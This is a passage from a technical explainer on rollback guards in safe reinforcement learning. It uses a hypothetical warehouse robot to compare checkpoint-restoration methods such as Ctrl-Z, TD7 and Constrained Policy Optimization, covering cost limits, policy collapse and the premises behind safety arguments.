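# Rolling back to the last safe policy in reinforcement learning: how the guard works and when it fails

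## Safe reinforcement learning and what is rolled back

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings (the environment) change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes an observation and outputs a probability for each available action. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely.

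Safe reinforcement learning requires more than high reward. Harmful events must also stay rare, both in the finished policy and often during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) gives the example of a two-legged robot that may damage itself if it falls, during training or afterwards. Any update to the network can make an agent worse at its task or more dangerous, and ordinary training has no step that restores the old network. A rollback guard tests the policy after each update and restores an earlier policy if the new one fails. The policy that last passed the test is the incumbent, the policy produced by the latest update is the candidate, and a saved copy of a policy is a checkpoint.

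### The training loop

In an invented example with round numbers, a warehouse robot carries parcels between shelves while people work around it. Each shift is one episode, and the robot's return (its total reward over an episode) is the number of parcels it moves in that shift.

Training runs in rounds. In each round, the robot works some shifts under its current policy while the learning program records the robot's observations, actions and rewards. For each recorded action, the program then estimates the advantage, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than the policy's usual outcome from that situation. Finally, the program updates the policy's weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. In the next round, the robot works new shifts under the updated policy.

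*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes a loop of this kind. Each update takes a series of small steps on one batch of data and stops early if the new policy has drifted too far from the one that gathered the data. The loop can run for many rounds. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) trained simulated robots for 1,000 rounds of 20,000 time steps each, so a guard that tested every candidate in one such run would make 1,000 decisions.

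### Return, cost and the limit

The robot also bumps into things. One way to discourage this is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each contact, but this requires deciding how many parcels to subtract. If the penalty is 5 parcels, a reckless route that gains 40 parcels and adds 6 contacts still increases the reward by 10. Belouadah and colleagues note that such penalties need careful tuning, without which the resulting policies are either too timid or keep violating the safety limits.

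The usual alternative keeps the two quantities apart. It is the constrained Markov decision process, a framework from Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function r, a cost function c that is never negative, a discount factor γ and a cost limit d. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. Each policy π then has an expected return and an expected cost:

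J_R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

The symbol E stands for the average over everything random, both in the environment and in the policy's own choices. A γ below 1 makes later events count for less. For a shift of fixed length γ can simply be 1, and then J_R is the average number of parcels per shift and J_C the average number of contacts. The task of the learner, in *SGPC* (2026), much as in older work, is to

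maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

For the warehouse robot the cost is the number of contacts with people or shelves, and d is 2 per shift.

The limit applies to an average, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly that this guarantees nothing about any single episode. For example, a robot that hits nothing for nineteen shifts and then hits something 40 times in the twentieth averages exactly 2 collisions per shift, which satisfies the constraint. Operators also can't observe J_C directly, because measuring the true average would take infinitely many shifts. They can only estimate it from the shifts they have run.

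Whether it makes sense to limit an average depends on what the cost measures. Wagner and colleagues separate soft constraints, such as wear or battery use, where a low expected amount is acceptable, from hard ones, where any violation is catastrophic. Most earlier work uses a positive limit, such as 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive limit makes no sense for collisions with people, and they set d to zero. Because costs cannot be negative, an average of zero means that violations have probability zero, so the formula can also express a hard constraint. Wagener and colleagues instead give the agent a cost of 1 once, when it enters an unsafe state that it can never leave. J_C then becomes a (discounted) probability of failure, and d is the failure probability that the designer tolerates.

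The warehouse limit of 2 counts brushing a shelf the same as hitting a person, which a real operator should probably not do. An agent is also likely to use the full allowance and make about 2 contacts. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 15 for ten existing algorithms, the agents on the easier tasks became less safe in line with the higher limit and gained little reward.

### How one update can ruin a policy

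The robot's policy determines which aisles it enters and therefore what the next batch of data contains, so a bad policy collects bad data. If an update sends the robot into a dead end, the next batch consists of recordings from the dead end. An image classifier, by contrast, still trains on the same photographs after a bad training step.

A small change to a policy's weights can make it perform much worse. OpenAI's teaching page *Trust Region Policy Optimization* warns that "a single bad step can collapse the policy performance", because networks with nearly equal weights may behave very differently. Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) looked for these sudden drops in *Cliff Diving*. They estimated which direction to move the weights to raise return, then measured return at points along that line. In many tasks, return held steady or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply.

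To test whether these cliffs affect learning, Sullivan and colleagues took 12 checkpoints next to a cliff and 12 elsewhere, trained each one briefly, and measured return over 1,000 episodes before and after. With the A2C algorithm, one setting reduced return by an average of 7.0% at the cliffs and raised it by 4.4% elsewhere. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that discourages large changes in action probabilities, return never fell by more than 0.2% at the cliffs. These losses are small, and they chose the checkpoints and settings to hit cliffs. The experiment shows that cliffs exist and can reduce return, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary run falls off one.

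What turns a drop into a lasting one is the loss of useful data, and Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, give the cleanest account of it. Their agent bids in a repeated auction against a rival who always bids 5. It starts with bids around 10, so it wins, and it earns more the closer it comes to 5 from above. Below 5 it wins nothing. The simplest of their learning rules, REINFORCE, computes its update from a recorded episode as

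g = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Gₜ

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at time t, ∇ is the direction in which the weights must move to raise that probability, and Gₜ is the return from time t onwards. Now let one update push nearly all bids below 5. Every Gₜ in the batch is zero, so g is zero, and the policy stays where it is. Informative samples carried it over the edge, and there are none on the other side to bring it back.

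This happened in the experiments, sometimes after the policy had improved. With one setting of an actor-critic method (a learner that trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how good each state is), all three runs improved, then fell to nearly zero reward and stayed there until training ended. Capping the size of each update kept REINFORCE at high reward in every run that tested the cap on its own, but some actor-critic runs collapsed despite the cap. Near one collapse, Kumar and colleagues found that the critic wrongly ranked losing bids above narrowly winning ones. The cap makes an update smaller but doesn't correct its direction. The auction is a toy problem with five bids per episode, and each setting was run only three times, but the argument about zero returns is arithmetic and applies to any task where failure earns exactly zero reward.

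Much larger policies can get stuck too. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language model whose policy moved far from its reference model after one very large update at step 20 of a training stage. A penalty on the distance then pulled the policy back, and the penalty term fell from 0.74 to 0.055. The model still learned nothing more about its task, which suggests that pulling a policy towards an old one is a poor substitute for restoring the old one.

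Collapse can also build up slowly. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) saw PPO agents collapse in three of six Atari games and three of four simulated locomotion tasks, even though PPO is designed to discourage large policy changes. The agents' internal representations had deteriorated throughout training. By the end, most neurons in the last hidden layer were inactive, the policy chose actions nearly at random with the same probabilities whatever the agent observed, and the network had lost so much of its ability to learn that it did not recover with further training. In such a run, many updates have already done damage before the one at which return falls.

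### Breach and collapse

A robot breaches its cost limit d when the expected cost of its policy, J_C(π), exceeds d. A performance collapse is a large and lasting fall in return, or rise in cost, during training. A breach is measured against a limit fixed in advance and a collapse against the policy's own earlier performance, so either can occur without the other.

Breaches are common and many of them are mild. A large family of methods multiplies the cost by a weight λ and revises the weight after every round:

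λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

with η a small step size. Belouadah and colleagues explain why this tends to oscillate. When the robot first goes over 2 contacts the weight is still small, so the contacts continue. By the time the weight has grown enough to stop them it is too large, and the robot turns timid until the weight comes down again. A run like that may cross the limit many times while return stays respectable.

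| Policy | Parcels per shift | Contacts per shift | Within the limit of 2 | Large fall in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 400 | 1.5 | yes | – |
| Candidate that hurries | 430 | 2.3 | no | no |
| Candidate that drives erratically | 90 | 11 | no | yes |
| Candidate that stands still | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |

The stopped robot in the last row is the hard case. It touches nobody, so its cost is zero, and a guard that checks only cost accepts its policy. The constrained problem also permits this policy, but ranks it below every other permitted policy that moves a parcel. On safety grounds, accepting it seems right as a short-term emergency stop. But the guard also makes it the incumbent, and will restore it the next time a candidate fails. If the learner resembles REINFORCE, a robot that never moves a parcel gives it only zero returns to learn from.

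Some real algorithms learn policies that are safe but nearly useless. Wagner and colleagues compared their method, SB-TRPO, with ten others on a task where a one-legged simulated robot must hop forward without exceeding a speed limit. They set the cost limit to zero. One of the other methods, C-TRPO, finished with a return of 4.2 and practically no cost. SB-TRPO reached 860, also at practically no cost, so a policy could be safe on this task and still perform well. Constrained policy optimisation, an older method that tries to keep each update within the limit, reached 880 with no cost at all. SB-TRPO's advantage over C-TRPO is less clear on the harder navigation tasks. In one of them, its return was 2.4 compared with C-TRPO's −2.5, but it incurred about twice the cost.

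The monitor, the part of the guard that measures, therefore has to check both numbers. It could require at most 2 contacts and, say, at least 90% of the incumbent's parcels. Checking return alone is not enough either, because the candidate that hurries would pass. Wagner and colleagues combine the two in "safe reward", which averages return over all episodes but counts any episode with a violation as zero. The stopped robot scores zero on this measure, and so does a robot that hits something every shift.

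### Other things called rollback

A policy rollback restores the network's earlier weights. It does not move the parcels back or repair the dented shelf. The word "rollback" has other uses in the field, and two related techniques are easy to confuse with policy rollback.

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) describes a method that returns the environment to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than the agent had estimated, while the agent keeps what it has learned. This is feasible in the small grid worlds used in the paper, but a warehouse cannot be reset this way.

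Another technique leaves the learned policy in place but hands control to a backup during an episode. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a conservative safety controller takes over from the learned one whenever it predicts a violation. SAILR (Wagener and colleagues) switches to a backup policy when the learned policy proposes an action that is sufficiently less safe than what the backup would do. The method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) switches to a cautious prior policy when the running total of cost requires it.

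In some variants of PPO, "rollback" refers to a change in the training objective and does not restore an earlier policy. PPO tracks the ratio w of an action's new probability to its old one, and removes the incentive to push w above 1 + ε or below 1 − ε. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) reverses the incentive outside these bounds, so that the objective pushes w back. In the notation of *Directional-Clamp PPO* (2025), the objective replaces w with −αw + (1 + α)(1 + ε) above the upper bound, where α sets the strength of the push.

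A true policy rollback can be very simple. The appendix of *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a single update sometimes caused a large drop in performance that took many rounds to repair. The remedy, called "rewind", saves the weights before every update and reloads them if the new policy has moved too far from the one that gathered the data. It checks only this distance, not return or cost.

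## How a rollback guard works

To detect that a policy has become worse, a guard has to observe the policy acting and compare the results with a baseline. The distance that "rewind" checks doesn't measure whether the policy has become worse.

### One round, step by step

Suppose the warehouse robot's incumbent moves 400 parcels per shift with 1.5 contacts, under the limit of 2. One round of the guard then goes like this:

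1. The program saves the incumbent: its weights, its test results and anything else that training would need to resume from this point.
2. The learner trains as usual and produces a candidate.
3. The program freezes the candidate's weights, and the robot works a number of shifts while the monitor counts parcels and contacts.
4. The program compares the counts with a standard, which can be absolute (at most 2 contacts), relative (at least 90% of the incumbent's parcels) or both.
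5. If the candidate passes, it becomes the incumbent. If it fails, the program loads a saved copy.

The freeze in step 3 matters because many learners change the weights after every time step. Without the freeze, the robot would finish a shift under a different policy from the one it started with, and the parcel count would not measure how well either policy performs.

A designer has to choose the number of shifts, the standard, which copy to restore, and how much of the learner to restore with it.

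### Ctrl-Z

In *Ctrl-Z*, Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019) built an early explicit guard of this kind and added it to DDPG and TD3, two learning algorithms they used with simulated robots. Both algorithms train a policy network together with one or more critics, and both sample repeatedly from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. DDPG is sensitive to its settings, and TD3 is a later, more stable design.

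Each cycle has 30 training episodes followed by 20 evaluation episodes. The weights change after every time step of training, so a candidate is usually the product of thousands of small updates. During evaluation the weights stay fixed. The program saves them with the 20 returns as a checkpoint, and compares those returns with the returns of every earlier checkpoint. The comparison uses the statistic

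ρ = (1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ R_curr(i) > R_prev(j) ]

where M is 20, R_curr(i) is the return of the current policy's i-th evaluation episode, R_prev(j) is the return of the earlier policy's j-th, and the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. So ρ is the share of the 400 possible pairs in which the current policy did better. It estimates the probability that an episode under the current policy earns more than an episode under the earlier one, and two equally good policies score about 0.5. If ρ falls below 0.1 against any checkpoint, the program reverts to the checkpoint with the lowest ρ.

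The statistic comes from the Mann-Whitney U-test, which uses only the order of the returns, not their size. Dasagi and colleagues had considered fitting a normal curve to each set of returns, but on one task, a hopping robot, the returns were too irregular and their distribution changed shape during training.

The inequality in the formula is strict, so a tie counts against the current policy. Ties hardly ever occur when returns are continuous, as they are for simulated robots. But in the auction that Kumar and colleagues studied, two policies that win nothing would tie in all 400 pairs. ρ would then be 0, and the guard would revert even though performance had not got worse. Counting each tie as half a win, a common convention for this test, avoids the problem.

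Dasagi and colleagues chose the threshold by training a REINFORCE agent to balance a pole on a cart. They tried thresholds from 0 to 0.5, with 50 runs for each. Values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the highest reward, and they used 0.1 from then on.

The main experiments used six standard tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In five (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid), a robot has to move forward as fast as it can, and in the sixth, Reacher, an arm has to reach a target. Each run lasted a million time steps, including evaluation. In one experiment, Dasagi and colleagues doubled DDPG's learning rate, which makes each update larger. Guarded agents recovered from the resulting collapses much faster than unguarded ones.

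Another experiment used random hyperparameters, each between 50% and 150% of its recommended value. The guard improved DDPG on five of the six tasks and made no significant difference to TD3. One would expect the guard to help the algorithm whose performance collapses more. The random settings also made collapses more likely than they would be in a carefully tuned system. The comparison is still relevant to a robot that works while it learns, because the results measure the return earned during training, including exploratory mistakes, and not just the quality of the final policy.

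### What a threshold of 0.1 lets through

The threshold is easier to interpret if returns follow a normal distribution. Suppose the current and earlier policies have the same standard deviation s, and the current mean is lower by Δ. The difference between one current return and one earlier return is then normal with mean −Δ and standard deviation s√2, which gives

ρ = Φ( −Δ / (s√2) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Since Φ(−1.28) is about 0.1, ρ falls below 0.1 only when Δ exceeds 1.28 × √2 × s, or about 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller declines pass. For a warehouse robot whose incumbent averages 400 parcels with a standard deviation of 40, the rule works out as follows.

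| Candidate's mean parcels | Drop in standard deviations | ρ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 0.50 | accept |
| 380 | 0.5 | 0.36 | accept |
| 360 | 1.0 | 0.24 | accept |
| 340 | 1.5 | 0.14 | accept |
| 320 | 2.0 | 0.08 | restore |

These are long-run values, and an estimate from 20 shifts will vary around them. A candidate whose parcel count has fallen by 15% will usually pass. The other thresholds that worked well on the pole task, 0.05 and 0.2, correspond to drops of about 2.3 and 1.2 standard deviations. The tolerance also grows with the noise. If shifts varied with a standard deviation of 100, the robot's parcel count could fall by 180 before the guard reacted.

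Dasagi and colleagues call 0.1 a significance threshold, and it sets how large a decline has to be. The probability of a false alarm is separate and also depends on the number of episodes.

Comparing the candidate with every stored checkpoint prevents small declines from adding up. Suppose the robot's parcel count falls by 20 in each cycle. Each candidate scores 0.36 against its predecessor and passes, so a guard that compared each candidate only with its predecessor would never stop the decline. Ctrl-Z also compares the fourth candidate, at 320 parcels, with the original, at 400, and rolls back.

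Because the test uses ranks, it can pass a candidate that occasionally fails badly. Suppose a candidate matches the incumbent in nine shifts out of ten, but in the tenth it crashes into a shelf and delivers nothing. It loses every comparison that involves the crash and half of the rest, so ρ is 0.45 and the candidate passes easily. Dasagi and colleagues count robustness to outliers as a merit of their test, but an outlier like this crash may be what a safety guard needs to catch.

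### TD7 and the worst episode

Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *For SALE*, made the opposite choice for TD7, an extension of TD3. They first measured how unstable TD3 is late in a run of five million steps. After any given evaluation, there was about a 30% chance that at least one of the next ten would be at least 50% worse. Published learning curves hide such drops because they average over many runs.

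TD7 holds the policy fixed for up to 20 assessment episodes, then runs the training steps it postponed. The policy's score is its lowest return in those episodes. If this score is higher than the checkpoint's, the policy becomes the new checkpoint. If any episode's return falls below the checkpoint's score, the assessment stops, so a bad policy uses few episodes. During the first 750,000 steps, TD7 assesses each policy on one episode because long assessments slow early learning. When it switches to 20 episodes, it multiplies the checkpoint's score by 0.9, since a single lucky episode may have set that score too high.

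The robot that crashes in one shift out of ten passed Ctrl-Z's test easily, but under this rule it has only a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) of completing 20 shifts without a crash.

TD7's checkpoints have a modest benefit for average return. Fujimoto and colleagues ran TD7 with and without them on five MuJoCo tasks, ten times each. After five million steps, Walker2d had a return of 7,397 with checkpoints and 6,519 without. Hopper and Humanoid also did better with checkpoints, while HalfCheetah and Ant did slightly worse, but the difference was larger than the 95% confidence intervals only on Walker2d. Judging each policy by its mean over 20 episodes gave much the same returns as judging it by its worst episode. The reason to use the worst-episode rule is therefore the argument about rare crashes, which average return tests poorly.

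### Deployment rollback and training rollback

When a candidate fails in Ctrl-Z, the program loads old weights into the learner and resumes training from them. In TD7, the learner keeps training from its current weights after a failure, and the program runs the checkpoint only when somebody evaluates or uses the agent.

TD7 uses a deployment rollback, which restores an earlier version of the acting policy while the learner continues training from its current state. Ctrl-Z restores the learner itself, so training resumes from the earlier point; this is a training rollback. A system can do both, and at different times.

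Deployment rollback suits a learner whose dips are temporary. TD3's return often drops and then recovers, and rolling back the learner after every dip would discard whatever it had learned since the checkpoint. Deployment rollback does not fix a lasting collapse like those of the bidding agent and of Moalla and colleagues' PPO agents. The old policy stays in service, but the learner keeps training without improving. Training rollback at least gives the learner another attempt, from a checkpoint at which it could still learn.

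In TD7, the current policy gathers all the training data, even when that policy performs badly. The checkpoint therefore protects only the people who encounter the finished agent, not those who work beside it while it learns. To protect them too, the warehouse would have to run the incumbent during shifts, and the learner would then have only the incumbent's data. An algorithm with a replay buffer, such as TD3, can learn something from another policy's data. PPO needs fresh data from the policy it is updating, so its candidates would have to practise in a simulator or a fenced-off part of the warehouse.

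### Which policy to restore

The "last safe" policy is not always the "best" one, though descriptions of rollback often treat them as the same. Dasagi and colleagues write in some places of reverting to the best earlier policy and in another of reverting to the last checkpoint, while their algorithm picks the checkpoint with the lowest ρ, meaning the one with the widest margin over the failed candidate. These three rules can each lead to a different policy. Suppose the warehouse has the checkpoints below, and a new candidate has just dropped to 250 parcels with a standard deviation of 40.

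| Checkpoint | Mean parcels | Standard deviation | Contacts per shift | ρ of the failed candidate against it | Rule that restores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (oldest) | 380 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.001 | widest margin |
| B | 430 | 100 | 2.3 | 0.05 | best so far |
| C (latest) | 400 | 40 | 1.5 | 0.004 | last safe |

The "best so far" rule restores checkpoint B, which breaks the limit of 2 contacts. A guard that ranks checkpoints by return alone will tend to choose such policies when rushing delivers more parcels. The highest measured score also usually overstates how good the policy is, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck.

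The "widest margin" rule restores A because A's results are so consistent that the failed candidate almost never beats them. Consistency is reasonable to want in a fallback, but the rule fails when the candidate delivers nothing at all. In that case ρ is zero against A, B and C, and the published algorithm has no rule for ties. A program that took the first match in its list would restore the oldest policy and lose the most training.

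"Last safe" restores C, the latest policy to pass a test on both parcels and contacts. Of the options that respect the limit, it gives up the least learning. But it relies on that one test, so if the test wrongly accepted C, the guard will restore a policy that should have been rejected.

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) tried a version of "best so far" on a 7-billion-parameter language model learning to write programs. The model trained with REINFORCE in ten campaigns of 20 steps each. Its success rate tended to rise and then crash within a campaign, typically from around step 17, so a check at the end came too late. To fix this, Lin started each campaign from the peak checkpoint of the previous one and let it run only three steps longer than the previous one had taken to peak. The model finished with a success rate of 22.2%, compared with 11.8% for ordinary training.

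That figure averages only three runs, and the remedy also shortened the campaigns, so restoring checkpoints may not explain all of the improvement. Lin also combined the remedy with GRPO, which scores each answer relative to a group of others. Two of the three runs improved on GRPO alone. The third collapsed in its final campaign and presumably didn't recover because no later campaign followed to restore the peak checkpoint. A deployment rollback at the end would have restored it.

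### What to restore along with the policy

A policy network usually depends on other components, and restoring only part of the system can leave the cause of the failure in place. The policy itself may consist of more than one network. In TD7, the policy receives its observations through a separate encoder that keeps changing during training, so Fujimoto and colleagues save the matching encoder with every checkpoint.

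The policy learns to favour actions that the critic values highly. If a restored policy trained under a faulty critic, like the one in the bidding experiments, the training would push it in the same direction again. Dasagi and colleagues describe saving the policy's weights in one passage and reverting to an earlier agent's parameters in another, so it is unclear whether they restore their critics too.

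Many optimisers also keep a running average of recent update directions (momentum), which still points towards the failure after a rollback. Dasagi and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing RMSProp and running it without momentum. To address the same problem, Barak Or (2026) restores the optimiser's state together with the weights in *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training*.

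Of all the components, the replay buffer has the strongest reason to be left out of a rollback. It holds recordings of what went wrong, and the robot has already gone through the contacts needed to collect them. Ctrl-Z adds its evaluation episodes to the buffer. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a robotics competition, kept its data through rollbacks as a training trick. Four times, it returned the policy to a checkpoint from a few days earlier and trained it on everything collected since, including data from the newer checkpoints. The aim was to get past stalled progress, not to improve safety. The paper reports that this worked reliably but gives no controlled comparison.

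A rollback can either restore the checkpoint value of the constraint multiplier λ, the weight that penalises cost, or keep the current value. The checkpoint value was evidently too small to prevent the failure that followed, so restoring it risks the same failure again. The current value has grown in response to the contacts, so keeping it makes the restored policy train more cautiously than before, and the policy may become too cautious. Keeping the current value seems the better default for safety. Neither Ctrl-Z nor TD7 provides evidence on this, because neither has a multiplier.

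### What a bounded-deviation theorem proves

Or's controller is a guard for neural network training in general, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. At step t the optimiser proposes new weights θ. The controller computes y(θ), the average error on a fixed set of 16 examples that the optimiser does not train on. It accepts the proposal if

y(θ) ≤ ŷₜ + ε

where ŷₜ is a moving average of the measurements at earlier accepted steps and ε is a tolerance. Otherwise it restores the last accepted weights and optimiser state, and leaves ŷₜ as it was.

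To test the controller, Or trained an image classifier and a small text model for 250 steps, with 20 random seeds. At step 120, he multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten steps. The guarded runs had a much smaller spike in error than the unguarded ones and recovered sooner. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. Neither model was trained with reinforcement learning, and the fault was artificial and abrupt. A gradual decay like the one Moalla and colleagues observed would be a harder test.

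The theorem states that after every accepted step, the measured signal is at most ŷₜ + ε. This holds for any optimiser, network and signal, because the theorem restates the acceptance rule. It rules out a large jump in the signal during a single accepted step.

The guard does not rule out a long series of small increases. The paper bounds the signal after t + 1 steps by y(θ₀) + (t + 1)ε, which grows without limit. If y is the warehouse robot's contacts per shift, starting at 1.5, and ε = 0.1, the bound after 1,000 updates is 101.5 contacts, while the limit is 2. The true worst case is milder because of the moving average ŷ. If the newest measurement has weight α in the average, an accepted step can raise ŷ by at most αε, so the signal after t + 1 steps is at most y(θ₀) + (1 + αt)ε. With α = 0.1, that is about 11.6 contacts after 1,000 updates, still nearly six times the limit. To fix this,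 the controller should also reject any candidate whose measured contacts exceed 2, whatever the recent average.

The theorem also covers only the signal y, so damage that y doesn't measure can grow while the inequality holds. For the classifier, y is exact because the 16 examples never change. But the robot's contacts vary from shift to shift, so its guard would have only an estimate of y, and the true average could be above the bound.

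Measuring y is also more dangerous in a warehouse. Running a classifier on 16 photographs hurts nobody, but a warehouse policy has to run test shifts around people, so it could injure someone before the guard rejects it.

A controller that rejected every proposal would also satisfy the theorem. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly retrains small language models and discards versions that do worse. On one benchmark, five successive attempts failed to beat an accuracy of 72.6%, and the system kept the old model each time. That may well have been the right decision, but the theorem can't show whether a controller is judging proposals well or being too cautious.

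### Evidence on return and evidence on cost

Ctrl-Z, TD7 and Lin's experiments all measure return or task success. Nobody appears to have published a test of policy rollback on a constrained benchmark such as Safety Gymnasium. There is therefore direct evidence that rollback can protect return, but we can only infer whether it keeps safety cost below a limit.

The nearest experiment tests recovery through further training, without restoring earlier weights. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2021) uses 12 tasks from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. One of its comparison methods, BACKTRACK, trains on reward until the policy exceeds the cost limit, then trains that unsafe policy on cost alone until it is safe again.

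On the eight tasks with wheeled or point-like robots, between 19% and 94% of BACKTRACK's policies during training were unsafe. On the four tasks with a four-legged robot, at most 9% were unsafe, but the final policies earned less than a tenth of the return of unconstrained PPO. So reacting to breaches after they happen can leave an agent in breach for most of its training. A rollback guard would avoid the slow return to safety, since it loads a policy that has already passed the safety check. It would still react only after a breach, and the learner might breach the limit again soon afterwards.

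*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* switches to a cautious policy before a breach, because it adds a pessimistic estimate of future cost to the cost so far. Under the paper's assumptions, the constraint holds in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number the designer chooses. But the method needs a cautious policy from the start, whereas a rollback guard falls back on one of the learner's own earlier policies.

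### The safety argument in five premises

The claim that rollback keeps an agent safe throughout training rests on five premises:

- **P1:** The monitor measures the harm that matters.
- **P2:** The monitor detects a decline from the data it has.
- **P3:** The harm done before detection is tolerable.
- **P4:** The restored policy is still safe.
- **P5:** Resumed training does not fail the same way again.

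P1 and P2 together ensure that a harmful decline leads to a restoration, but either can fail without the other. P1 fails if a warehouse monitor uses a bumper sensor to count contacts, because it records nothing when the robot passes so close that people jump out of the way, however many shifts it observes. P2 fails when the monitor counts the right thing but has too few shifts to detect a change, or when its threshold is too lax, as with the robot that drops from 400 parcels to 340 and still passes.

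Whether the guard satisfies P3 depends on the schedule. Suppose the robot follows Ctrl-Z's cycle, and an early update in the 30 training shifts makes it drive erratically, with 11 contacts per shift. The program compares results only after another 20 evaluation shifts, so the robot could make around 550 contacts before the guard restores the last safe policy. The incumbent would have made 75 in the same 50 shifts. An operator might accept this if the contacts only scuff shelves. If a single contact can injure somebody, rolling back afterwards doesn't satisfy P3, and the candidate first has to pass a test where it can't injure anyone.

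P4 concerns the period after the incumbent is restored. The incumbent passed its test in the warehouse as it was then, and new shelves or staff may have made that result obsolete. P4 also fails if the incumbent was never safe and passed by luck.

P5 is needed because training continues. If the learner returns to the same weights with the same critic and settings, it may well fail the same way again, causing another 550 contacts each time. P3 then has to cover the total from all the failures, not just one. P5 matters less under a deployment rollback in which the incumbent policy is used for every real shift and candidates run only in simulation, because repeated failures there waste computing time but injure nobody.

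## Constraining the update so that it need not be undone

A rollback guard tests the policy after the update instead of limiting the update, which makes P3 hard to satisfy when the tests take place around people. An older family of methods limits the update so that the candidate is unlikely to be much worse than the incumbent.

### Mixing in a little of the new policy

Kakade and Langford proposed conservative policy iteration in 2002. Ordinary policy iteration estimates how good each action is in each situation, then switches to the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate. The switch is risky because each estimate assumes the robot takes one unusual action and then returns to its old behaviour. If the robot takes unusual actions everywhere, it soon reaches situations that its old data barely covers.

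Conservative policy iteration moves only part of the way. The new policy is a mixture, which *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) writes in essentially this form:

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ̄

Here π is the old policy, π̄ is the greedy policy, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the robot follows the greedy policy in one decision out of ten, chosen at random, and the old policy in the rest.

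A bound from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, shows why a small α is safe. Let A be the average advantage of the greedy policy's actions over the situations that the old policy visits, and let ε be the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the greedy policy has in any single situation. Applied to the mixture, the bound becomes

J_R(π_new) − J_R(π) ≥ αA/(1−γ) − 2γα²ε/(1−γ)²

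The first term is the gain predicted from the old data, and the second is the worst loss that visiting different situations could cause. The gain is proportional to α and the loss to α², so if A is positive, a small enough α always improves the policy.

α may have to be very small for the guarantee to hold. With γ = 0.99, A = 0.1 and ε = 1, it must be below about 0.0005, so the greedy policy makes at most about one decision in 2,000. The best α is half of that limit and guarantees a gain of about 0.0013. If each step earns at most 1, the return can be as high as 100, so learning at the guaranteed rate would take tens of thousands of updates. Mixing is also poorly suited to neural networks, because after 1,000 rounds the policy would be a mixture of 1,001 networks.

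### The trust region

A trust region applies the same caution to a single network by limiting how far one update may move the policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as the probabilities move further apart. The learner averages the divergence over the states that the old policy visits and requires the average to be at most a limit δ.

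Distance matters because of an identity that Achiam and colleagues take from Kakade and Langford. The exact difference in return between a new policy π′ and an old policy π is

J_R(π′) − J_R(π) = (1/(1−γ)) · E[ A^π(s, a) ]

where A^π is the advantage under the old policy, but the average runs over the situations and actions of the *new* policy. Before the new policy has acted, nobody knows which situations it will visit. Trust-region methods therefore average over the old policy's situations, which the learner has already recorded, and call the result a surrogate. The surrogate is accurate for tiny changes and gets less reliable as the policies move apart.

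### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues extended this idea to cost in Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). Each update maximises the surrogate for return, subject to two conditions:

J_C(π) + (1/(1−γ)) · E[ A_C^π(s, a) ] ≤ d

average KL(π′, π) ≤ δ

J_C(π) is the incumbent's cost, estimated from its own episodes. The next term is the surrogate for the change in cost. In it, A_C^π is the cost advantage, which is how much more or less harm an action leads to than the incumbent's usual behaviour. If the warehouse robot's incumbent makes 1.5 contacts per shift and the limit is 2, CPO allows only candidates whose predicted increase is at most 0.5.

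A contrived case shows how the prediction can fail. Suppose the robot makes 500 decisions per shift, and γ is 1. One decision is whether to enter a narrow aisle, which the incumbent does in 1% of shifts. Once inside, it has a 1% chance of driving fast. Driving fast there adds 10 contacts. An update raises the chance of entering to 50% and the chance of driving fast there to 99%.

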